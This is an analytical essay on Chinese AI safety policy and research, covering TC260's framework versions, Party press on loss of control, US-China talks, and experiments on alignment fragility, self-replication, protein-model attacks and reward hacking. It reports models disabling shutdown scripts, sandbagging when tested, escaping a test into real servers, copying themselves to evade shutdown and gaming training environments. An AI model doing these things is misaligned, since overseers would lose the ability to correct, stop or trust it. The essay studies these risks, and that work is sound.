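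An opportunity to create one may be coming. On 3 November 2026 an official from the National Development and Reform Commission said that China was speeding up work on AI legislation and planned safety standards for the whole life of a model, the news site 凤凰网 reported in *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). The same commission had vouched for CnAISDA the year before. The official also promised transition periods to ease the burden on companies, so even a strict testing requirement might take a while to affect them.

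## Government documents and diplomacy

Chinese officials were writing about human control of AI before ChatGPT existed. In September 2021, the science ministry's advisory committee published ethical norms that allow people to halt an AI system at any time and require AI to remain "always under human control". Xi Jinping used the same Chinese phrase at the World AI Conference in July 2026. In the 2021 norms, the phrase appears alongside the right to decline an AI service, so the drafters were probably thinking of ordinary products. By 2026, officials were using it about models that might escape, so the phrase alone doesn't reliably show when they began to worry about that.

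China and the other governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 were much more explicit. They saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the most capable models and mentioned the problem of keeping them aligned with human intent. But they promised little beyond further talks and research. In Seoul six months later, more than two dozen governments signed a ministerial statement that proposed work on thresholds for severe risks. China took part in that summit but did not sign the statement.

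The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 puts its plan for a system to supervise AI anquan in a passage on public safety, near biosafety and the safety of food and drugs. It covers generative AI separately, in a passage on managing online content. This separation suggests that the leadership was using "AI anquan" to mean more than censorship.

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and challenges, and called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Risk was a small part of the session, which was mainly about self-reliance in chips and software and about putting AI to use.

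Other Chinese documents have repeated Xi's wording, though. Chen Zhimin's *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (2026) quotes the July 2026 speech, in which Xi called for the same systems and ended the sentence with the phrase about human control. Two months later, TC260, the standards committee, copied most of that sentence verbatim into version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, and writers for the Party press have repeated it too. Chinese officials routinely repeat the leader's words, so finding the sentence in four documents is evidence of only one opinion.

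### Three versions of the framework

TC260 issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) in September 2024 to carry out Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, according to the framework's introduction. It contained China's first explicit scenario of humans losing control of AI in the future, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). TC260 could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

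In version 2.0, a year later, the scenario began with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. TC260 also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website linked the principle to threats to human survival and to the possibility of "AI breaking loose". Jiang describes the broader change as a move from a static list of risks to governing a system throughout its life.

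In its September 2026 preface to version 3.0, TC260 states that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models optimise themselves and go through recursive self-improvement (自我递归提升), where AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same. TC260 calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the technology's speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control.

A box in the chapter on inherent risks describes three kinds of behaviour:

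- Some models, after an order to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on working.
- Some noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of a test environment to get a better score and intruded into real systems outside.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to control a model, interrupt it or trust the results of its safety tests. Elsewhere in the framework, it warns that an agent with a legitimate task could independently form the intention to attack a computer system and, in a severe case, cause a large incident without warning.

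Western AI safety researchers have the same worries, use the same example of the shutdown script, and rely on the same evidence. TC260 attributes the cases to industry reports and does not name the models, but the third closely resembles an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Two of OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to find the test's answers. The box therefore adds little to the evidence that models do these things, but it does show that officials found the reports credible enough to print under the supervision of China's main internet regulator.

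*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), notes that Chinese literature had no established definition of "loss of control" (失控) for AI. In ordinary use, it says, the word can mean either that something stops working according to the rules or people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to operate and manage it. An AI agent that deletes the wrong folder is out of control in the first sense.

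Version 3.0 covers both. Under the principle on preventing loss of control, TC260 specifically mentions agents whose behaviour becomes uncontrolled. It lists AI that escapes human control entirely among the "derivative" risks, along with effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. In the Chinese text, the section on derivative risks is about two pages long, while an appendix on managing agents is nine.

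TC260 also calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), in the same sentence in which it promises to study shared norms for catastrophic risks. It recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new products under supervision and make mistakes without the usual penalties.

### Rules and advice

Companies do not have to follow version 3.0, and the rules that they do have to follow are mostly about other things.

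| Text | Legal force | Treatment of severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding on services for the public in China | Deal with content, data and users' rights, and have no clause on loss of control |
| Labelling rules for AI-generated content (2025) | Binding | None |
| Third Plenum decision (2024) | Directs Party and state bodies | Sets the goal of supervising AI anquan |
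| Guidelines on agents (May 2026) | Official guidelines from the internet regulator and other agencies | Include "operational loss of control" among security risks |
| Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Advice | Covers deception, resistance to shutdown, autonomous attacks and recursive self-improvement |

Under the 2023 measures, providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep their models from producing content that undermines state power. They must also respect privacy and intellectual property and try to prevent discrimination. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

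The guidelines on agents are closer to frontier AI safety. Under them, according to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. These measures would help with an agent that escapes human control, but also with one that is badly written, and most of the incidents that prompted Chinese regulators to act in 2026 were of the second, more ordinary kind. OpenClaw, an agent that spread rapidly in China early in the year, led to warnings about malicious plug-ins and leaked data. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users, which got more than a million views on one social network, according to Concordia AI.

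Technical standards could turn more of the advice into practice. TC260 set up a working group for AI safety on 20 March 2026, the one that Zhou Bowen chairs. Until then a group that also covered quantum computing had done most of the work. In April TC260 published six priorities for the year:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
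- the security of chatbots that imitate people
- agent safety
- safety guardrails
- data security and the protection of personal information

None of the six is specifically about loss of control or weapons, though the work on agents and guardrails could touch on both. Concordia AI regarded the six as the most immediate tasks and expected fuller plans to follow. The group also has a mandate to propose a structured system of standards, which would give the framework some force. The standards take longer to produce than the framework, which gets a new edition every year. TC260 drew up a system in January 2025 to implement version 1.0, but by the spring of 2026 it had not published an update to match version 2.0.

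### How high a priority?

The best evidence that loss of control ranks low is a report the think tank CAICT published in November 2025, which rated it a medium-to-low priority. According to Concordia AI, CAICT sorted risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Dangers that are severe, likely and already present in current systems came first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence scored very high on severity but low on likelihood and technological maturity.

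CAICT took the danger seriously enough to recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation, roughly what many Western researchers were asking for ten years earlier. Its method counts distance in time twice, because a risk from a technology that does not exist yet scores low on both near-term likelihood and maturity. Someone who expected the technology to arrive soon, or thought preparations would take many years, could accept CAICT's view of the severity and still rank the risk much higher. The report came out eight months before the Hugging Face incident. Still, CAICT tests models and advises the ministry, so its ranking probably matters more in practice than a professor's signature.

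A report for the World Internet Conference in November 2025 discussed risks to human survival and proposed international protocols for halting dangerous deployments. But Concordia AI found that official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. When version 3.0 came out, the state broadcaster CCTV interviewed Wang Zhiwei of the internet regulator's data and technology centre about gaps in current governance. Wang talked about contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, weak guardrails and overlaps with data protection. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the prevailing view among Chinese policymakers is that AI is powerful but governable.

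The push for growth is the other half of the explanation. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI throughout the economy. CAICT's governance report that year presents safety as the core of a "development flywheel", something the industry needs to keep growing. This framing leaves little room for the possibility that safety might require the industry to stop. In 2023 the State Council announced plans for an AI law, but later legislative plans have been vaguer. In August 2026 a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research on AI legislation.

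### What the Party press prints

The starkest official language so far appeared in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. An article signed Qing Yuan, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), stated that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers take the article as the journal's own view and see no change of policy in it. Some Chinese readers also understand 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

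The article's proposals are much milder than its warnings. Qing Yuan wants uncrossable red lines, but also "reasonable" room for industry to experiment and the right of each country to choose how it regulates. In the part of the article that *Qiushi*'s website republished later that month, Qing Yuan recommends beginning international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The reason is partly practical, since Qing Yuan thinks distrust between the major powers has blocked joint risk assessment and limits on military AI. Still, the recommendation suggests that Qing Yuan does not think an intelligence explosion is close.

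An earlier piece on the same website, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), shows where some of these ideas come from. It retells the Hugging Face incident and asks whether AI could really get out of control. Zhong cites Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk in support of the view that it could. The piece uses Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips to argue that a machine could do great harm without malice. It cites Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, for the sceptical view. Zhong sides with those who are worried and blames America's market-led approach for the incident, but rejects any halt to development.

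Every expert in Zhong's article works in the West. By Goldman's argument about a guru and his followers, the article adds almost nothing to what Hinton had already said, unless Zhong checked Hinton's reasoning and could have rejected it. CAICT's governance report also drew on foreign work. According to Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, it cited a German research centre's paper and Stanford's AI Index, and listed "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of more capable models. One of the report's authors is affiliated with the Ministry of Public Security. This is good evidence that the field's ideas have reached the Chinese state, but it is only weak evidence that those ideas are right.

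Party journals also print the opposite view. In June 2026 *Hongqi Wengao*, another Party periodical, published Yang Jianlei's essay *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026). Yang describes AI as a new tool of production with no consciousness or values of its own, and thinks that panic about machines replacing humans could lead to strategic misjudgement. Yang then discusses China's advantages in electricity and industry and its dependence on foreign chips. Loss of control does not require consciousness, so Yang's argument does not directly address that worry. But the essay appeared five months before Qing Yuan's warning, which suggests that the Party had not settled on a line that its writers must follow.

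### Is anquan just political control?

Critics of the argument from China can point to plenty of evidence, starting with China's binding rules, which require political conformity. CAICT observed, in the report that ranked loss of control so low, that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. Official use of the term "alignment" is also partly political. TC260 warns in version 3.0 that false or biased training data can damage a model's "value alignment" and lead it to produce illegal information. Illegal information in China includes a good deal of ordinary political speech, so a Chinese company that reports progress on alignment could mean that its chatbot no longer discusses Tiananmen Square.

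But officials now write about dangers unrelated to speech, such as a model editing its shutdown script or recursive self-improvement. The Third Plenum document separates these dangers from control of speech, and version 3.0 does too, with a separate heading for behaviour that departs from expectations.

Both sides describe the government accurately, but they rely on different documents. Catastrophic risks appear mainly in the government's advice, while the content controls are in the law. The charge is therefore strongest against anyone who cites the strictness of Chinese AI regulation as proof of concern about extreme risks, and much weaker against someone who cites version 3.0 itself.

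Content control could still help frontier safety somewhat. Regulators who can keep a chatbot off the market for its political answers already have staff, a registration system and a practice of testing before release. They could use these to block a model that helps people make pathogens. But they would need different tests, and developers who have spent years learning to pass political tests will not have learned much about pathogens.

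### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Chinese and American officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The pledge was narrow and had no means of verification, but it covered a specific decision that both sides could understand.

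While those talks stalled, China created its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is meant for development as much as for safety. Chen lists its subjects as development strategy, governance rules, technical standards, help for poorer countries and joint research. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi made four proposals, on open innovation, risk, cultural diversity and global governance. He said AI should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo. The proposal on risk included keeping AI under human control.

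The two governments had agreed in May to start talking again. At their September summit in Washington, they produced the plan for an incident channel and, according to the White House, agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", CBS News reports. The name commits neither side to anything. The channel could be useful, because an attack by a runaway agent might look like an attack by the country it came from. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that companies and researchers in the two countries need direct channels too.

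Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November for their third summit of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI and that, by Trump's account, they discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump spoke the next day of "joint guardrails". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That commitment would go well beyond the nuclear pledge of 2024, if both sides understand it the same way. But the details come from American officials, and jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little.

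China did not sign a smaller agreement ten days earlier, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The Next Web reported that the United States, Google and Meta did not sign either. Beijing may have preferred its own organisation, and its missing signature, like the signatures on the scientists' statements, is weak evidence of how seriously Chinese officials take the risks.

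### What else Beijing might want

Sincere concern would explain much of this record, but so would at least three other motives, and a government can hold all of them at once. Conduct that we would expect from one motive but not another helps to tell them apart.

If Beijing mainly wanted standing abroad, it would give its strongest warnings to foreign audiences and prefer projects that win goodwill to projects that constrain its own developers. Its choice of projects fits this explanation well. China founded an organisation with 29 members while leaving CnAISDA without staff, and *Qiushi* recommends starting with climate and disaster relief. The warnings fit less well, because Qing Yuan used stronger language than Chinese diplomats usually do in an article written in Chinese, for a journal whose main readers are Party officials. However, the article is about global governance and praises the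 new organisation, so the author was clearly thinking about foreign policy.

American export controls give China another motive for safety talks, which is to get access to chips. In the July speech, after calling for human control, Xi called for opposition to countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI and put their own security above that of others. TC260 lists the controls as a safety risk. A government that used safety talks mainly to get chips would make its cooperation conditional on getting them and would walk away when Washington refused. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who thought the new curbs would test relations. Xi still urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules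 as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This is only mild evidence against chips being the main motive, because an appeal commits China to nothing.

Warnings about human survival are also a poor argument for giving China access to chips. If frontier AI could escape and threaten everyone, that is a reason to limit who can build it, and American officials could quote *Qiushi* to defend chip controls. A government that cared only about chips would play down the danger, as some of China's state press does. The *Global Times*, for example, attacked Anthropic's call to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic. Official texts that affirm the danger are therefore a little more credible, because they slightly weaken China's position in the chip dispute.

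Concern for domestic order best explains the binding rules. The 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. That exemption makes sense if regulators are worried about what citizens read. If they were worried about loss of control, they would want to cover models inside the laboratory, because a model can escape before it is released. If a Chinese laboratory's unreleased model did what OpenAI's did in July 2026, the developer's testing would fall outside China's main rules on generative AI, even though TC260 describes such a case in version 3.0.

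Concern about AI can be sincere even when it also serves domestic order, though. A ruling party that tolerates no rival centre of power has selfish reasons to fear AI systems that ignore orders, and also to fear other people's systems. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security across the board, The Straits Times reports. Chen was worried about hacking, which supports the field's claims about catastrophic misuse more than its claims about loss of control.

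Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the law to contain a "safety valve" that lets the State Council suspend the development or deployment of AI systems that pose extreme risks, under strict conditions. According to Concordia AI, Zhou admits that Chinese lawyers do not agree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law at all. Adopting the proposal would reveal more about the government's motives than another speech, because using the power would slow growth, would not loosen export controls, and would add little to censors' existing ability to block chatbots. A government that sought approval abroad might still adopt the power and never use it, so stronger evidence would be a budget for the tests that trigger it, or a Chinese laboratory that had to stop training a model.

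## Experiments by Chinese researchers that test safety claims

TC260 took its examples of misbehaving models from industry reports. Chinese researchers also run their own experiments, which can provide evidence about the models as well as about Chinese opinion.

### How much research there is

According to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Chinese researchers published nearly 15 papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months to May 2024, up from six a month in the previous seven months. Concordia's July 2026 report counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The number of key research groups rose from 11 in the first report to 28 in the second. Twenty of the 28 are at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in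 ten.

Concordia's 2024 count included preprints and published papers to which Chinese authors had made a substantial contribution. It covered only research on large models or on AI models for science, which excluded many relevant papers about smaller models. It also excluded pure security topics, such as protecting a model's weights from theft. Concordia called a group "key" if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, on at least three of these papers. Some of the 11 key groups were not wholly Chinese. One was Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia, and the people behind ByteDance's relevant work were based in the United States.

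The comparison between 2024 and 2026 is rough because it uses a single month for one and a six-month average for the other. The number of key groups depends even more on the method. It fell from 13 to 11 between Concordia's 2023 and 2024 reports, even though research was growing fast, because Concordia had made its criteria stricter. But the nearly fourfold rise in papers is probably too large to be explained by Concordia's counting method alone.

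None of these figures separates research on loss of control from research on content filtering or jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Concordia sorted the 2024 papers into alignment, robustness, systemic safety and monitoring. Alignment was the largest group, but it included work on social norms and on making models forget harmful facts. The categories also grouped tests for power-seeking with tests for toxic language. Research on the inner workings of frontier models was scarce.

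Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* lists 13 technical papers from June to September 2025, which give a rough idea of the share of research on loss of control. One of them, on self-replication, is plainly about loss of control. Three others are close to it: one on provable safety under extreme threats, one on agents that change for the worse as they modify themselves, and one on what happens inside a model instructed to deceive. Most of the rest deal with misuse, jailbreaks or fine-tuning that removes safeguards. Loss of control therefore makes up between 8% and 31% of the list, depending on whether the three related papers count. The overall share is probably lower, because Concordia chose these papers for readers interested in frontier risks.

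The mix of topics may also be changing. In early 2025, Concordia AI's newsletters covered papers on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI that is more capable than people. In 2026, its *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* featured papers on agent security and on interpretability, a topic that had been scarce two years earlier.

### Does alignment training last?

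Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and picks up bad behaviour along with good. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples to make it helpful and harmless. By 2024 researchers knew that a little more fine-tuning could undo the effects of this second stage, sometimes even when the new examples were benign. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) at Peking University tried to explain why. Their corresponding author, Yang Yaodong, is one of the IDAIS signatories.

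Ji and colleagues base their explanation on the link between prediction and compression. A program that predicts text well can also compress it well, by giving the shortest codes to the words most likely to come next. Training one model on several datasets is therefore like compressing them all with the same method. Since the model has limited capacity, it does best overall by favouring the largest dataset.

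They then prove a theorem about a model trained on three datasets. D₁ is very large and stands for pre-training, D₂ is much smaller and stands for alignment, and D₃ is a tiny disturbance, such as somebody's later fine-tuning. As D₃ grows, the model gets worse at compressing both of the others, but it gets worse at D₂ faster, by a factor of roughly |D₁| / |D₂|, where the bars mean the size of a dataset. They write the result in the form of Hooke's law for springs:

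F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔDᵢ

Here F is the force of the disturbance, and ΔDᵢ is the change in how far the model's behaviour lies from dataset i. When someone pulls on two springs joined end to end, the same force acts on both, but the weaker one stretches further. If the pre-training data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, a disturbance that moves the model one unit away from the pre-training data would move it 10,000 units away from the alignment data.

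Ji and colleagues call this property elasticity. They define a model as elastic if a simple procedure can return it close to its original behaviour using far less data than it took to align it. The theory predicts "resistance", meaning that aligning a model is harder than reversing the alignment, and "rebound", meaning that a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster. Rebound is the more useful test of the theory because most people would expect extra training to make good behaviour last.

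Both predictions held in experiments on models of several types and sizes. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the result as showing that training a model back towards its unaligned state consistently gave a lower training loss than aligning it had. This means the model fitted the new examples more easily. When Ji and colleagues reversed the alignment, performance fell quickly at first, then much more slowly once the model was near its pre-trained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training data. If this pattern continues, alignment will become easier to undo as developers scale up models and data.

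The theory is easier to criticise than the experiments. The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, but developers train on them one after another, and a model often changes most in response to the most recent training data. The proof also assumes that the datasets are independent and that their contents follow a particular statistical distribution. The experiments do not depend on these assumptions, so the effect could be real even if the explanation is wrong. Unaligned text may be easier to predict than careful, aligned text, which could also explain the result on training loss.

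The word "resist" in the title is a metaphor, since a model that slips back towards its pre-training does not want to do so. The study therefore supports the claim that alignment is fragile, but is not evidence about whether models scheme against their developers. It also counts against the field's claim that its techniques make models safer, at least for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune.

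*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* extends the theory from whole datasets to individual training examples. The aim is to keep a model safe as it continues to learn. This suggests that other researchers find the theory useful, but it is weaker evidence that the theory is true, because the extension starts from the original findings.

### Can models copy themselves, and would they?

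The scientists at the Beijing IDAIS meeting made replication one of their red lines because a model that can copy itself to other computers would be hard to shut down. During 2024, OpenAI and Google reported that their models could not do this. That December, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai et al., 2024) reported that two weaker models could do so.

A team from Fudan University in Shanghai tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, in versions with about 70 billion parameters each. The researchers connected each model to software that let it make plans and run commands on a computer. They then told the model to replicate itself on the same machine, and left it alone. A trial counted as a success only if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Qwen succeeded in nine trials out of ten and Llama in five out of ten. Neither model refused,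 which suggested to the team that the developers had not trained them to refuse.

Ten trials are enough to show that both models can do the task, but too few to measure how reliably they do it. The underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81% for Llama, and from 56% to nearly 100% for Qwen. If the two models were equally good at the task, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in seven.

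There are stronger objections to the title. The Beijing red line prohibits replication without explicit human approval and help. These models had approval, because the researchers had told them to replicate, but not help. The task was also a fairly easy form of replication, since the models had access to their own files and did not have to break into a computer, pay for one or hide from anyone. In an early trial, one system copied itself to a second machine, but the team had set up that machine for the purpose.

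Pan and colleagues also describe a system that avoided shutdown by making a copy first. This is weak evidence of self-preservation, because the researchers had added code that responded to the shutdown by ordering the system to replicate. Another trial seems to show little survival instinct, since a system that was struggling to start its copy shut down its own model by mistake and ended the attempt.

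These findings and those of OpenAI and Google could both be correct, although they seem to conflict. Pan and colleagues mostly followed the companies' method, but had their systems plan three steps ahead and reason in more detail. They also chose open models because a system built on OpenAI's o1 or Google's Gemini has no access to its own weights, so a copy would still depend on the company's server and would stop working if the company switched it off. The difference in results shows that a "low risk" rating can depend on the software around a model and on who holds the weights.

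The experiment supports concerns about misuse rather more than the idea that AI will slip out of human control on its own. It best supports a scenario in which a person deliberately tells an open model to spread, and Pan and colleagues describe the shutdown case as the work of a "bad actor". In that scenario, it does not matter that the model acted on instructions, and the lack of refusals is the most worrying part of the result.

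In March 2025, researchers at the same Fudan school published a larger test, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves, and that the ability increased with general intelligence. This makes the original result less likely to be a fluke of two models. But the other 21 systems failed, so the first paper does not show that most systems of the time could replicate themselves. The share that succeeds depends on which systems the researchers choose, and it will rise as developers replace old models with better ones.

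Shanghai AI Lab dealt with the most important objection later in 2025, in a paper called *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. As Concordia AI describes it, the researchers wanted to know whether agents would replicate when nobody had asked them to. In one scenario, the load on a system suddenly rises, and an agent could make copies of itself to monitor the load better. In the other, somebody reduces the resources that the agent runs on. The researchers divided the process into four stages:

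1. The agent recognises that its situation calls for action.
2. It forms an intention to replicate.
3. It succeeds in creating a copy.
4. It checks that the copy has achieved its purpose.

The division into stages helps separate ability from inclination, because an agent that fails at the third stage is less able than one that succeeds but no less inclined to try. The Fudan experiments measured only ability. Shanghai AI Lab tested 21 models, and more than half showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

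That result is closer to loss of control, though the scenarios leave room for an innocent explanation. A human engineer might also start more copies of a program when demand rises, and engineers often automate this. An agent that makes too many copies under pressure may have misjudged the situation. The scenario with reduced resources is more troubling because copying looks more like a response to a threat, but it may still have been only a way to finish the task. Up to ten of the 21 models did not show the tendency, so it is not an inevitable result of building capable agents.

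Still, the three papers together look like ordinary scientific progress. Within a year, Chinese researchers had gone from testing two models to testing 32, and from asking whether a model can copy itself on command to asking whether it will do so without being told to. This is some evidence, of a kind that signed statements can't provide, that research on the subject is maturing.

### Dangerous proteins and stripped safeguards

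Researchers from Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Zhejiang University, Stanford and Princeton built SafeProtein to test whether attackers can get AI models that design proteins to produce harmful ones. The test uses 429 experimentally confirmed toxins and viral proteins. According to Concordia AI, attacks on widely used models succeeded up to 70% of the time, often regenerating harmful sequences or structures despite the safety filters.

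The experiment was a real test of the filters, because a low success rate would have been reassuring, but it was a weaker test of the danger. The 70% success rate is the highest the team found, and all the proteins were already known to science. A person who gets a model to regenerate a known toxin still has to make it, and might have found the sequence in a database anyway. A harder test would measure whether the models can design something new and harmful, though there are good reasons not to publish the results.

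Researchers at Zhejiang University have also worked on defence. They linked harmful and safe proteins in a database by their biological properties, and used the database to steer three protein models away from the harmful ones. Concordia AI reports that the models became safer and kept their useful abilities.

Two other defences are meant to solve the problem that Ji and colleagues described. Researchers at South China University of Technology accepted that attackers can fine-tune the safeguards out of an open-weight model, and tried to make this pointless. They trained a model to answer dangerous questions with harmless, irrelevant information, so that someone who asks how to build a bomb might get instructions for making coffee. Fine-tuning this model to answer dangerous questions then damages its general ability to follow instructions. The method did better than its rivals on several benchmarks,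 but an attacker can still choose a different model.

A team from Peking University and Tsinghua tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a model entirely. Most methods for making a model forget only suppress the information. The team instead altered the model's internal representations with an irreversible mathematical operation, and says that retraining cannot bring the knowledge back. It tested the method on school science and a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and got better results than with the alternatives.

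The claim that the knowledge cannot be recovered is a strong one, because researchers have used fine-tuning to undo some of the best earlier methods. The obvious next experiment is for another laboratory, with no stake in the method, to try to recover the knowledge.

### Cheating and deception

Reward hacking happens when a model gets a high score in training without doing the task. Western researchers worry that a model rewarded for cheating will learn to cheat more generally. In China the problem is also a practical one, because a model that has learned to game its training tasks is a worse product.

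CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, report that two thirds of the training environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in their Git logs. A Git log records past changes to a program, so a leak there can let a model look up the solution. Many of the tasks could therefore reward cheating, but the finding does not show how often a model cheated or whether it then behaved worse elsewhere. Whether it behaved worse elsewhere matters more for safety, and testing this would require comparing models trained on leaky and repaired versions of the same tasks.

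CMLKevin and Sun run a Chinese AI safety community and want to audit such environments for a living, so they have a reason to stress the problem. They estimate from conversations with employees that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. They say that project leads want their senior researchers on capabilities, and that most people consider a slower development cycle too expensive. If they are right, much of the evidence on reward hacking inside Chinese companies will come from staff fixing a product. DeepSeek has worked on reducing reward hacking in agents, a subject Concordia AI covered in October 2026. This work is mild evidence that the problem is real, since a company has little reason to assign engineers to a problem it does not have.

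The evidence on deception in Concordia AI's list from the summer of 2025 is thinner. One of the 13 papers, by researchers at Hangzhou Dianzi University and Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, examines how a model's internal representation of truth changes when the model is told to deceive. This work could help people build a lie detector for AI. But a model that lies on request is only following instructions, as the Fudan systems were when they copied themselves. Worries about loss of control mainly concern models that deceive people without being asked.

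*Your Agent May Misevolve*, another paper on the list from Shanghai AI Lab and others, comes closer to that concern. It deals with risks that emerge when agents change themselves as they work, and so with misbehaviour that no user or developer intended.

### Repeats, extensions and Chinese questions

Some of these experiments repeat a Western test on other models, some produce a new result on a question Western researchers had already asked, and a few address a question that came from China. The table gives examples and, for each, the result that would have counted against the claim.

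| Experiment | Relation to Western work | Result that would have counted against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fudan, replication on command | Western test on other models | Failure or refusal in nearly every trial |
| Peking University, elasticity | New result on a Western question | Thoroughly aligned models reverting more slowly |
| Shanghai AI Lab, unprompted replication | New result on a Western question | Agents making no copies unless asked |
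| SafeProtein | New result on a Western question | Filters that blocked nearly all attacks |
| Shanghai AI Lab, SafeWork-R1 | Question of Chinese origin | Safety improving only at the expense of capability |

Shanghai AI Lab built its SafeWork-R1 model to follow Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law, under which safety keeps pace with capability. The lab's FLAMES benchmark tests for Chinese values such as harmony as well as the usual standards of harmlessness. A harmony score is not evidence for or against the field's claims about catastrophe, though it may matter to a developer in Shanghai.

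New results on Western questions are the most common kind in the table, which fits the wider record. In the research that Concordia AI surveyed in 2024, Peking University and WeChat AI had substantial success planting hidden triggers in agents that shop online or use software tools. A Tsinghua group and the company RealAI tested Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V with images designed to fool them. Chinese researchers had plainly taken up the field's questions, but fewer had retested specific Western findings, perhaps because journals and conferences everywhere prefer new results.

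Failed attempts to reproduce Western safety results are even harder to find, and none of the 13 papers on Concordia's 2025 list is presented as one. The closest case in the Chinese work on self-replication is the Fudan team's failure to confirm the companies' reassuring results on other models. That finding was easy to publish because it was a warning about AI, whereas a team that looked for a dangerous behaviour and found nothing would have had a less interesting paper.

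Publishing only positive results could make those results much weaker evidence. Suppose an experiment gives a positive result 80% of the time if an effect is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. A positive result from a single experiment then has a likelihood ratio of 8. If ten teams ran the experiment and published only positive results, at least one positive paper would be almost certain if the effect was real, but would also appear 65% of the time if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio for at least one published positive result would then be only about 1.5. Chinese researchers could reduce this problem by announcing their experiments in advance or by publishing null results.

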